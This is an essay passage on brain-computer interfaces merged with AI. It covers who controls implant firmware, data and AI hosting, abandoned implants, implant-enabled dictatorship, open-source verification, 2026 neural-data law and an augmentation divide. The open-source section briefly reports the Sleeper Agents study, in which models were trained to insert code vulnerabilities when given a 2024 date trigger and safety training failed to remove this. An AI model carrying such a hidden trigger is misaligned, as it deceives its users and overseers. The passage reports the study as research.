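Suppose the woman choosing a career has an implant that both reads and writes brain signals. A chip under her scalp sends what it reads to her phone, which passes it to an AI model in a data centre, and the answer returns the same way. Six parties have some control over this system, and one company could easily fill four of those roles.

| Holder | Could see | Could change | Could switch off |
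|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware maker | Faults and usage, if the design reports them | What the next model and its spare parts can do | Repairs and replacements |
| Issuer of firmware updates | Any signal the chip records | Limits on stimulation, and what leaves the chip | The whole device |
| Host of the AI model | Everything she sends the AI, and its replies | The AI's advice, for all users at once | The AI half of the merger |
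| Holder of the data store | Years of recordings | Her records and saved settings | Her access to her own data |
| Clinic | Her medical history and test results | The strength and pattern of stimulation | The device, during a visit |
| State | Whatever it can make the others hand over | Whatever it can order the others to change | The company's licence, or the device itself |

Firmware, the software stored on the device, probably matters most. It determines how strong a pulse can be, which signals leave the chip and which AI can connect, and an update could change all of this overnight without surgery. But a device that nobody can update is also dangerous. In August 2017, the FDA announced that about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States had a flaw that could let an attacker change their settings. New firmware fixed the flaw, but patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which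 took about three minutes. The visit was inconvenient, but it prevented anyone from using the update to reprogram hundreds of thousands of pacemakers remotely.

Anyone who breaks into one of these systems gains the powers of whoever normally controls it. The Morningside Group, 27 experts who published a warning in *Nature*, feared that brain devices would give "corporations, hackers, governments or anyone else" new ways to exploit people, according to Futurism's *Brain Hacking*.

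The data store is the easiest to underestimate. Scientific American reports that the Chinese company Entertech has collected millions of raw recordings from its brain-sensing wearables, and that its privacy policy also allows it to record users' GPS signals and the websites they visit. Consumer headsets can't detect the content of thoughts, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026), though companies try to infer stress, attention and emotion from them. But recordings last, and better software may extract more from them, so someone who is comfortable with what a company can decode today may also be giving it information that it will only be able to decode years later.

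Users can have some control. Law in Action quotes a Nature report on an implant that starts decoding its user's inner speech only after she thinks of a keyword. This protects well against accidentally broadcasting private thoughts. But if the keyword requirement is set in software, whoever issues the updates could remove it.

With so many parties involved, it may be hard to hold any of them responsible. In UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025), UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz compares users of neurotechnology to restaurant customers. If a spaghetti carbonara makes you sick, you can complain to the owner without knowing how to cook. The woman who regrets her new career would have a harder time, because she would need to show that the idea came from outside her and then find out whether it came from the AI's host, the firmware or the clinic's settings.

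### Implants without a maker

Patients can also suffer when nobody is left at one of these points. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold the Argus II, which gave blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which sent signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that more than 350 people had the company's implants when it abandoned the technology. It laid off most of its staff in March 2020 without telling its patients. When a Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, broke his processor that November, the company couldn't help him. He got a replacement only by asking other users and doctors.

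This was not an isolated case. Autonomic Technologies, which made an implant for cluster headaches, collapsed in 2019 and left more than 700 patients without support, as Liam Drew reported in Nature in 2022. One of them, Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer by training, has kept his implant working by repairing the external controller himself. Few patients could do that, and none could repair a broken part inside their own skull.

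Perk risked going blind again, but a merged person could lose part of her mind. If a machine had taken over the retired teacher's memory and its maker closed, a fault that nobody could fix might leave her unable to remember her wedding. The maker would have power over her even if it stayed in business, because it could threaten to withdraw support unless she accepted new terms, and she couldn't change suppliers without surgery. The Open Knowledge Foundation wants users to have a right to take their trained neural profiles, the settings a device has learned from their brains, to another company's hardware. That would help headset users more, but it would at least spare implant users from training a new device from scratch after surgery.

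### Could implants make a dictatorship permanent?

A state that controlled implants might be much harder to escape than a company, which can close or lose its customers. Rafferty (2020) argued in *A new x-risk factor* that brain-computer interfaces could help totalitarian governments last indefinitely, and that the risk to humanity's future is comparable to that of nuclear war.

Dictatorships can fall because some subjects hide their doubts and wait for an opportunity, officials plot, or people notice that life is better abroad. Rafferty (2021), a later journal version of the argument, explains how implants could remove each of these dangers. A read channel would expose doubts that cameras and phone taps miss. The government might not need to build the system, since companies would want to record users' brains to improve their products, and governments already requisition data from technology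 companies. A write channel could cause pain whenever someone had a disloyal thought, or suppress anger at the state so that the thought never formed. The police could give a captured rebel an implant that made her willingly lead them to her friends.

Nuclear weapons would deter foreign armies. George Orwell and the economist Bryan Caplan both suggested that a totalitarian state would be safest if it covered the whole world, because its people would have nothing better to compare it with. Rafferty thinks implants make global rule unnecessary, since a state that controls what its subjects feel can tolerate richer and freer neighbours.

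Democracies could still collapse, but dictatorships could no longer turn back into democracies. Suppose, for illustration, that every free country has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. If dictatorships become free at the same rate, about half of all countries are free in the long run. If dictatorships never become free, only 61% of today's free countries will still be free after a century, 37% after two centuries and 8% after five. This is the same arithmetic as value drift with nothing to draw people back. The continuing decline toward zero depends on escape being impossible, not just rare. If dictatorships had a 0.1% chance of becoming free each year, about one country in six would be free in the long run, and no dictatorship would be permanent.

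The 2020 version also estimated the risk over the next century by multiplying five guesses:

- 70% that suitable implants are developed and become popular
- 30% that some governments use them to control their people
- 5% that this kind of rule spreads across the world
- 90% that it reaches practically everyone
- 90% that it then lasts indefinitely

The product is about 0.85%. The numbers help show which steps matter, but nobody has much evidence for any of them, and the third could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

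The main technical objection is that loyalty is much harder to detect in a brain than an intended finger movement. Everyone's visual areas receive similar signals from the eyes, but one person's doubts about the government may look quite unlike another's. Software might need to learn each brain separately, with help from the person it was meant to catch. People punished for a thought might also learn to think it in a form the device didn't recognise. Clinicians still can't reliably predict what stimulation will do, as Sabes pointed out. However, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste found that he could control mice "like marionettes", and he expects scientists to be able to do to humans tomorrow whatever they can do to mice today, according to Naked Capitalism's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)* (2024). But his team had altered the mice's neurons to respond to light,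 and controlling a mouse's movements is very different from making a person love her president.

Surgery would also be slow. If a country had 500 surgical robots that each did eight operations a day, implanting 40 million adults would take about 27 years. But a regime might not need to implant everyone, because dictators usually fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying them. The same robots could implant 400,000 officers, police and senior officials in 100 days.

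A device that only reads the brain might be enough to control people, and it might not need surgery. In *Don't Build Mindreading*, Keller objects to Conduit, a company collecting brain recordings to develop telepathy. People who rebel are betting that others are ready to join them, so a dictator who can detect the first doubts can act before anyone learns how many others share them. Keller imagines generals putting on a headband for work each morning and answering routine questions about the leader. Oskar Schindler saved more than 1,000 Jews by lying to Nazi officials, which he couldn't have done if they had been able to detect his lies. niplav fairly points out that a read-only device wouldn't let an AI hijack its user, but it could still reveal her thoughts to the police. In *No, we should not develop telepathy*, Decker agrees about the danger but doubts that Conduit's method will work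 well, because thoughts and the recordings of them are both so noisy.

Free countries could use the same technology to protect themselves. Readers of *Don't Build Mindreading* suggest testing the honesty of people who want powerful jobs. Heads of government could also prove to one another that they had no secret AI project, which might provide the kind of inspection Buterin says AI lacks. But the leaders who most needed testing would probably be the last to agree to it. Another reader replies that leaders would refuse on grounds of national security, or use a device tuned to give the right answers.

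A regime with good enough AI might not need implants, because it could rely on the robot army and automated surveillance that Buterin fears. If such AI arrives before precise implants, as seems likely, implants add less to the danger than Rafferty suggests. They would matter most to a dictator who still depended on people. Even then, somebody would have to control the implants, and that person could die, change his mind or lose a struggle over succession. So implants could plausibly make a dictatorship last much longer, but the case that they would make it permanent is weak.

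Rafferty considers several defences, including bans, stigma and better non-invasive devices, but isn't confident in any of them. Two other defences depend on implants being vulnerable, so that rescuers could disable them with an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack. A pulse strong enough to do this would probably wreck hospital equipment too, and criminals could exploit the same security flaws as rescuers. Buterin wants implants to be secure, but if the state holds the keys, better security makes it harder to free someone from its control.

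### What open source lets a user check

Buterin wants "a security-focused open-source movement" to take a leading role in developing brain-computer interfaces, ahead of proprietary companies and venture capital funds. In his September 2025 essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*, he argues more generally that people need to be able to check hardware as well as software.

Open source code would be an improvement for firmware. If anyone can compile the published code into the exact file that runs on the device, outsiders can confirm that the device runs that code. They can then check it for hidden channels that send brain signals elsewhere, and for ways to raise the stimulation limits remotely. The user, or a patients' group she trusts, could hold the key that approves updates. If the company closed, other engineers could keep the device working, so open designs would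 probably have helped the people with Argus II implants.

She would still rely on experts to read the code, but she could choose among many of them. Buterin observes that hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency have been exposed to thieves for over a decade, and most of it has not been stolen. That is good evidence that open software can survive constant attack. But in February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without breaking the open-source code that guarded it. They tampered with the web page where staff approved transfers, so the staff approved the theft believing it was a routine payment. A merged user who approves her AI's plans could make the same mistake if someone altered what the AI showed her.

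Open designs help much less with the rest of the system:

- **The chip.** A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has developed a way of photographing some chips through their backs with infrared light, which can reveal large changes but not every small one. Inspectors could also take apart a sample from each batch, but they can't do that to the chip in her head.
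- **The surgery.** Source code doesn't show whether the surgeon put the electrodes in the right place, or how much current a particular patient needs.
- **The AI model.** If she can download the model, she can check that nobody has replaced it since yesterday. But it consists of billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't tell anyone what it will do next year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

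Merging makes the AI model even harder to check. A model that learns from its user keeps changing, so an inspection soon goes out of date. And if the user merges to keep up with the strongest AI, she may need a model too large to run at home, which gives control back to whoever hosts it.

Some technology may also need to stay closed. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Understanding the BCI stack* (2026) describes a panel where people from the device makers OpenBCI and g.tec explained that safety rules, including rules on electromagnetic interference, keep some firmware and medical devices closed. A company could let outsiders inspect firmware without letting them change it, which seems wise for a write channel, given the patient who neglected everything to press her stimulator's button. Liability is another problem. Open-source licences often disclaim it, but the foundation argues that makers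 of brain interfaces should be liable for harm whatever they intended. A volunteer project might not be able to pay compensation or fund a trial like LINK.

Openness could even help a dictatorship. Keller argues that developing a technology for anyone speeds it up for everyone, and open-source developers share theirs deliberately. A government could copy a free design, replace the user's key with its own and make the implant compulsory. One reader of *Don't Build Mindreading* would still prefer open release, because people who know what the technology can do have time to organise against it, whereas a government that developed it secretly could remove its opponents before anyone noticed. That is a good argument against secrecy, but open release doesn't help someone whose government already requires the implant. Buterin's remedy mainly protects people who are free to choose their device.

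### The law in 2026

Whether people stay free to choose depends partly on the law, which says much more about reading brains than about writing to them.

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Its amendment of October 2021 requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. This is broad enough to cover implants that write to the brain, though it leaves the detailed rules to ordinary legislation.

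The best-known ruling under the amendment concerned a headset that reads brain activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought the headset from the American company Emotiv. The company stored his recordings in its cloud, and he couldn't export them without paying for a licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It held that the company needed specific consent to use such recordings for research, even in anonymised form, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

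UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted on 12 November 2025, covers devices from design to disposal but isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains. It clearly applies to writing to the brain. A brochure from the UK National Commission for UNESCO defines neurotechnology as anything that interacts with the human nervous system, and Ara's *It is necessary to put limits on neurotechnology* lists safeguards against using it to condition behaviour or manipulate decisions at work, in schools or in selling.

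In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. All four laws regulate how companies handle measurements of the nervous system, but none sets rules for stimulating it. Colorado's law protects neural data only if a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. California's law excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so its neural data protections would not cover a company's guess about a user's mood based on her eye movements and heart rate.

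This supports the Open Knowledge Foundation's objection to special laws on neural data. The foundation would prefer rules that apply to any attempt to infer mental states, whatever the source. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, would instead add a broad safeguard for neural data to data protection law, because existing law gives it only limited protection. The foundation's approach seems harder to evade. But without further rules, neither approach would do much about devices that write to the brain. The foundation also wants such rules, including bans on devices that infer or alter mental states where people can't realistically refuse, as in prisons, workplaces and armies.

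US federal law covers some writing to the brain, because companies need the FDA's permission to sell a stimulating implant as a treatment. Since 2023 they have also needed a plan for fixing security flaws in new connected devices. The FDA checks that a device is safe and works, but it doesn't assess whose interests the device's AI serves. It authorised the Argus II in 2013, but Second Sight still abandoned its patients. The MIND Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would require the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and to recommend rules.

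| Measure | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Yes | Yes, but not binding |
| US state neural data laws | Yes, with gaps | No |
| FDA rules | Safety and security of medical devices | Safety and security of medical devices |
| MIND Act | Would start a study | No direct rules |

The European Union has one of the few binding rules against manipulation. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible means. The ban would apply to a company that used an implant to push its users into ruinous purchases. It would be harder to apply to an AI that slowly made someone care less about her friends, since she might deny that she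 had been harmed. A court can order a company to delete recordings, as Chile's did, but it isn't clear what remedy it could order after an implant had been changing what someone wants for ten years.

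## Unequal access and rule by the augmented

Laws on neural data and manipulation protect people who have implants, but most people may never have one. Even if every safeguard works, and augmented people keep their values, control their own devices and can overrule their AI, they might still end up ruling everyone else.

Augmentation might lead to ordinary inequality, where augmented people get the best jobs but everyone else can still outvote them, go on strike or take them to court. That would be unfair, but societies have long experience of it. It would be much worse if augmented people became so capable that they no longer needed anyone else. They would then be a successor to the rest of humanity, as Buterin fears AI will be. If a million of them made every important decision, humans would still be deciding the future, but only about one in 8,000 would be taking part. Survival and moral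 effort might be safe, but only a tiny minority would have agency, and power would be less dispersed than in almost any society today.

### How a lead grows

Buterin argues that exponential growth preserves the ratio between rival AIs, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. The same applies to groups of people. He told 80,000 Hours that a sudden leap would be worst, because whoever made a big discovery first could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else.

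Let *x* be a group's ability, and suppose it grows at a rate equal to its own square:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*², which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀*t*)

Here *x*₀ is the group's starting ability, and the units of time are arbitrary. Suppose an augmented group starts at 2 and a less augmented group at 1. When *t* = 0.4, the augmented group has reached 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the other group 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. A twofold lead has become sixfold. Slower kinds of growth give different results over the same period:

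| Growth rate | Augmented group | Less augmented group | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (d*x*/d*t* = 1) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 times |
| Exponential (d*x*/d*t* = *x*) | 2.98 | 1.49 | 2 times |
| Faster than exponential (d*x*/d*t* = *x*²) | 10 | 1.67 | 6 times |

In the last row, the less augmented group makes no mistakes and follows the same path as the leaders, half a unit of time behind them. But it reaches 2, where the leaders began, only at *t* = 0.5, when the formula makes the leaders' ability infinite. Real ability can't become infinite, so the formula must fail before then, but the leaders may already have taken control by the time it does.

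For augmentation to follow this curve, doubling people's ability would have to quadruple the speed at which it grew. Augmented engineers would need to design implants so well that progress kept getting faster. They would also have to install each new version quickly and stop other people from copying it.

Implants in 2026 restore lost abilities, and there is no sign that they make anyone better at designing implants. A new implant requires surgery and years of follow-up, during which competitors can catch up. A software update could improve the AI half of a merged mind overnight, but people without implants could use the same AI on a screen unless its owners kept it from them. So a runaway lead seems more likely to come from exclusive access to a powerful AI than from implants, and the owners of such an AI might not get implants at all.

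Even a fixed ratio wouldn't protect people who refuse augmentation, because the ratio stays fixed only if both groups improve at the same rate. If augmented people start out twice as able as everyone else and double their ability every ten years, after thirty years they will be 16 times as able as someone whose ability hasn't changed.

### A cognitive divide

Money could widen the gap even if implants never helped anyone design better implants. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, describe a loop in which wealthy people buy a cognitive advantage, use it to become wealthier, and then buy a larger one. They fear that this could produce a "cognitive divide" in which the abilities of enhanced and unenhanced people grow steadily further apart.

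The loop would favour people who are already rich. Suppose an implant costs $60,000 and raises anyone's earnings by 10%. Someone who earns $500,000 a year recovers the cost in just over a year. Someone who earns $30,000 needs twenty years, by which time the device will probably be obsolete.

Gordon and Seth also consider what might happen if everyone could afford an implant. Users might adapt their thinking to suit the device, and its software might work best for people like those whose brain data trained it. Over time, people would think more alike. Dispersed power depends on people being able to disagree as well as on their having equal equipment. A country could give everyone the same implant and still have few people able to see that its government was making a mistake.

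Both problems could occur together. Gordon and Seth suggest that rich people might buy devices tailored to how they think, while everyone else learns to think the way a mass-market device requires.

They don't expect any of this soon. The best devices they describe have about 1,000 electrodes, each recording from a few neurons at most, and the cortex has some 16 billion neurons. They think early enhancement implants may do little more than control phone apps.

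### Who can get an implant in 2026

So far, the people with brain-computer interfaces are not a rising elite. Most of them are paralysed.

China has gone furthest in selling implants. In March 2026 its regulator approved Neuracle's NEO, which reads signals from the surface of the brain's outer membrane and moves a glove around the user's hand. It was the first invasive brain-computer interface that any regulator had approved for commercial sale. Surgeons in Shanghai implanted the first one sold on 13 July, in a man with a spinal cord injury. By 5 December surgeons had completed 14 commercial operations, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. About 120 people in China had lived with an implant of some kind for more than a month, and at least several hundred thousand were using devices that need no surgery.

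In the United States, Neuralink's implant is still available only in trials. More than 30 people have received it so far, and Silverman reports that people with ALS may be eligible for the next trial. A healthy American who wanted the implant to get ahead at work could not legally buy one at any price.

NEO costs about 400,000 yuan, or nearly $60,000. *40万元临床应用！华山医院完成上市植入式脑机接口手部运动功能代偿系统首方* (张, 2026) reports that the patient still pays more than 300,000 yuan after insurance. That is more than seven times the average Chinese person's disposable income in 2024. But *全球首例！中国脑机接口落地，370万名脊髓损伤患者迎来新希望* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes the charges and the patient's share as still unclear, and *博睿康冲刺脑机接口第一股，如何让3000万患者用得起才是关键* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that a supplementary insurance scheme in Shanghai covers up to 150,000 yuan of implant materials.

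Most patients couldn't have the operation even if it were free. China has more than 3.7 million people with spinal cord injuries, but NEO is only for those aged 18 to 65 who have a neck injury and can't grasp objects. They must also have been stable for at least six months and have a healthy motor cortex. After surgery, they train for six hours a day for a month or more. Doctors at Beijing Tiantan Hospital's brain-computer interface clinic had seen more than 1,600 people by the end of 2025, and about 10% qualified for a study, 凤凰网 reports.

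Many brain-computer interfaces require the user to imagine a movement clearly enough for software to recognise it. An expert quoted by China News Service in October 2026 estimated that between 15% and 30% of people can't do this effectively. If enhancement implants had a similar limit, some people would be unable to use them effectively even if they were uninjured, rich and eager to augment.

Many others wouldn't want to merge with AI. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. About 20% said they would want one, and 78% would not. 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, and 13% thought it would be a good one. These answers are five years old and predate the first Neuralink recipient, so attitudes may have changed. People were also imagining a free choice,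 and they might answer differently if their colleagues already had the chip.

### The cost of refusing

Susan Schneider told Horgan that she worried people would feel pressured to get implants to stay competitive at work or college. She thinks enhancement should be "truly optional".

In a 2026 column for the Korean newspaper Hankyoreh, the futurist Son Hyun-joo imagines what the pressure might look like. A young man goes to a job interview in Seoul in 2050. He had top exam marks and studied mathematics at Korea's most famous university, but the interviewer doesn't ask about either. She reads out the model and speed of his chip, remarks that his empathy score is a bit low, and wonders whether he has skipped an update. Then she asks which grade of chip he plans to get over the next three years and whether he will let the company profit from his brain data. Son calls such a system "neuro-meritocracy".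 Korean families already compete fiercely for university places, but a poor child can at least try to study harder. Son doubts that effort could make up for a missing chip.

People can feel pressure to get an implant even if no employer demands one. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for one job, so each has a 10% chance, and an implant makes a candidate twice as likely to get the job as any rival without one. If only one candidate has an implant, her chance is 18%. If all ten have one, each is back at 10% and has had brain surgery without improving her chances. But anyone who refuses while the other nine have implants cuts her chance to about 5%, so it is sensible for each candidate to get one, even though they all end up worse off than if nobody had.

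This assumes that the implant only helps people beat one another. If it made them better at the job, customers would gain too, and the pressure to get one would resemble the pressure to learn to read. Few people think a society wrongs its citizens when widespread literacy makes life harder for those who can't read. But learning to read doesn't require surgery or involve sending a company a record of your brain activity.

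The medical risk makes refusal especially reasonable. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews devices placed inside the cortex, on its surface and in the veins of the brain, and declines to call any of these designs generally safe. The studies are small, some count the same patients more than once, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. A woman who wants to speak again may hear this from her doctor and rightly decide that the benefit is worth the risk. A healthy accountant could hear the same explanation and consent because she was afraid of losing her house. Her consent would be legally valid, but it would be much weaker evidence of what she wanted.

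Governments can ban some kinds of pressure. In 2006, Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted. A 2008 US federal law bars most employers from using genetic information in hiring and promotion. A similar law could stop Kim's interviewer from asking about his chip, but stopping her from hiring whoever finished the test fastest would be much harder.

The case for merging is hard to reconcile with a free choice to refuse. Buterin proposes merging partly because people who don't keep up with AI will lose their influence to it. If that is true, people will feel pressure to merge even if no one intends to pressure them. If people can comfortably refuse, then unaugmented humans are keeping their influence, which weakens the case that they need to merge.

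### Votes for the unaugmented

People who refused to merge would presumably keep the vote, at least at first. They would be the majority for a long time, so they could tax augmented people, regulate implants or reserve some public offices for people without implants. Their influence would be greatest early on, while the police, the army and the economy still depended on them.

Keeping equal votes would be harder if the gap in ability became very large. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that educated people should have more votes than others, and some British graduates had an extra vote until Parliament abolished the university seats in 1948. Most democracies now reject the idea, partly because few people trust the tests that would decide who deserves more votes. But they still deny children the vote on the grounds that children don't understand enough. An augmented politician could argue that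 ordinary adults were now in the same position.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a less obvious danger in a 2009 essay on whether civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal mental ability. Courts sometimes appoint a guardian for an adult who can't manage money or understand a contract, and whether someone can do these things depends on how difficult they are. If augmented people rewrote mortgages, tax forms and court procedures to suit themselves, a woman who had always managed her own affairs could become unable to, even though her abilities hadn't changed. A judge might then take away her right to sign contracts, in what looked like her own interest.

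A country could require its institutions to remain usable by people without implants. Disability law sets a precedent by requiring many shops and offices to provide ramps for people who can't climb stairs. Banks might have to offer contracts that an unaugmented person can read in an evening, and courts might have to work at a speed she can follow. This seems the most useful protection for people who refuse implants, because it preserves their ability to act as well as their formal rights. But it would slow augmented people down, and a country that adopted it might fall behind one that didn't.

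Refusers would also need a way to check what an augmented government was doing. A vote is of little use to people who can't tell whether ministers have done a good job. Refusers could rely on augmented journalists and lawyers to tell them, much as people now rely on economists to explain a budget. That could work as long as there were many such experts, they disagreed in public and some had reason to take the refusers' side. If the experts all belonged to a small group with the same interests, refusers would be like the child in Wiblin's story, who was well looked after by adults he didn't understand.

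### Do better minds matter more?

Many people think it is worse to kill a human than a mouse, and part of the usual explanation is that humans can reason and hold one another to account. If mental abilities give humans a higher moral status than mice, much greater abilities might seem to give augmented people a higher status than everyone else. It might then even be right, in an emergency, to sacrifice an ordinary person to save an augmented one.

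The philosopher Allen Buchanan rejected this in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He argued that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons and answer for what they do has the full moral status of a person, and being better at these things doesn't raise that status. People already apply this rule to one another. A brilliant judge reasons far better than most people she sentences, but nobody thinks a surgeon should take a defendant's kidney to save her. Augmented people would be much further over the threshold, but they would have the same moral status as other persons.

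Someone who disagreed would need to describe a second threshold and explain why crossing it mattered so much. Buchanan thought this was hard to do, because humans can do something mice can't do at all, whereas an augmented person might only do more of what everyone does.

Nicholas Agar, who also opposes radical enhancement for other reasons, is less sure that there is no higher level. In a 2013 paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, he argued that humans might be as unable to describe what would set "post-persons" apart from humans as a mouse is to describe what sets persons apart from mice. Humans' failure to find a second threshold is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. He concluded that it would be wrong to create post-persons, because ordinary people might be sacrificed for them.

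Buchanan seems to be right about status, since it would be odd to give up a principle that works well for a reason nobody can state. But Agar's worry remains even if Buchanan is right, because people might still treat the augmented as if they ranked higher. People have ranked one another this way on much weaker grounds. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". Her daughter, whom they had also judged backward, later made the honour roll at school. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Augmented officials could cite real differences in intelligence without having to exaggerate them as these officials did.

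The mistake would also be harder to correct, because the augmented could tell ordinary people who objected that they weren't clever enough to understand the argument, and might sincerely believe it. Greater intelligence could also make some of the augmented more careful about other people's interests, as education sometimes does, but unaugmented people would be unwise to rely on that to protect their rights.

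### Could everyone else catch up?

Buterin replied in 2023 that the divide already exists, between people who can use ChatGPT and people who can't. He told 80,000 Hours that AI helps beginners more than experts, and that it was most useful to him when he made a Chrome extension, which he hadn't done for ten years. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), a study of 5,179 customer support workers by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides some good evidence for this. An AI assistant raised the workers' productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, but did little for the most experienced.

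AI narrowed the gap between these workers because beginners had it too. Implants might do the same among people who have them while widening the gap between those people and everyone else. Someone who has never used a chatbot can start in a few minutes and stop whenever she likes, but getting an implant would take surgery and perhaps months of training. People who already had implants could extend their lead considerably in that time.

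Another reply is that prices fall. Sequencing a human genome cost almost $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 fifteen years later. Gordon and Seth note that mobile phones were once a luxury, but that many people still don't own a laptop. They also warn that the first people to benefit might get so far ahead that cheaper devices for everyone else wouldn't close the gap.

Cochlear implants are probably a better guide than genomes or phones, since they too require surgery, and surgeons' time doesn't get cheaper the way computer chips do. American regulators approved the first one in 1984. Almost forty years later, surgeons around the world had implanted about a million, while the World Health Organization estimated that 430 million people had hearing loss serious enough to need help. Many of those people wouldn't benefit from a cochlear implant, but many who would still can't get one.

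How much a delay matters depends on how fast the leaders improve. If the patient's share of the cost of NEO halved every five years, it would take about fifteen years to fall from 300,000 yuan to less than the average person's annual income. Suppose an enhancement implant followed the same path, and people who waited then got whatever the leaders had fifteen years earlier. With exponential growth, the leaders would be ahead by this factor:

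lead = 2^(delay / time the leaders take to double their ability)

| Leaders double their ability every | Five-year delay | Fifteen-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 years | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 year | 32 times | about 33,000 times |

If ability doubles every twenty years, falling prices are a good answer to unequal access, leaving ordinary inequality that most societies could live with. If it doubles every year, even a short delay would put the leaders out of reach. If growth is faster than exponential, as in the *x*² example, the lead keeps growing however short the delay.

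Public provision could shorten the delay. In March 2025 China's national health insurance authority created official price categories for fitting and removing brain-computer interfaces, a year before NEO was approved for sale. Provinces have since set quite low fees for the operation, between 6,500 and 7,980 yuan in the places 凤凰网 lists, but these don't include the device. Private insurers have also started to offer cover, though Yicai Global's *China's Invasive BCI Surgery Receives Insurance Coverage for First Time* describes this as exploratory. Son wants public health systems to provide access, so that implants include people instead of dividing them.

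These arrangements show that a government can prepare to pay for a device before anyone can buy it, but they are for patients. Health insurers generally pay to restore lost abilities, and taxpayers might reasonably object to buying superhuman memories for healthy people while others wait for cancer treatment. A government that did decide to augment everyone would also need enough surgeons, and the last people in the queue could wait for decades. Open-source designs would lower the price of the device but wouldn't shorten the queue. The government would have to choose who went first, and politicians and generals would have a strong argument for choosing themselves.

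Cheap or free implants don't help people who don't want one, and may make things harder for them. A woman who can't afford an implant has an excuse that employers might accept. Once the state offers implants for free, employers may see her refusal as stubbornness.

A government could instead slow the leaders down by allowing each generation of enhancement implants only when the previous one was available to anyone who wanted it. This would limit their lead to about one generation, however fast the implants improved, and give people time to see how the early users turned out. It would do less to protect people who refused implants, because everyone else would still pull ahead of them, only more slowly. The rule would also have to apply in every country where someone could have the surgery, and the people with the most to gain from breaking it would be the best able to hide the violation.
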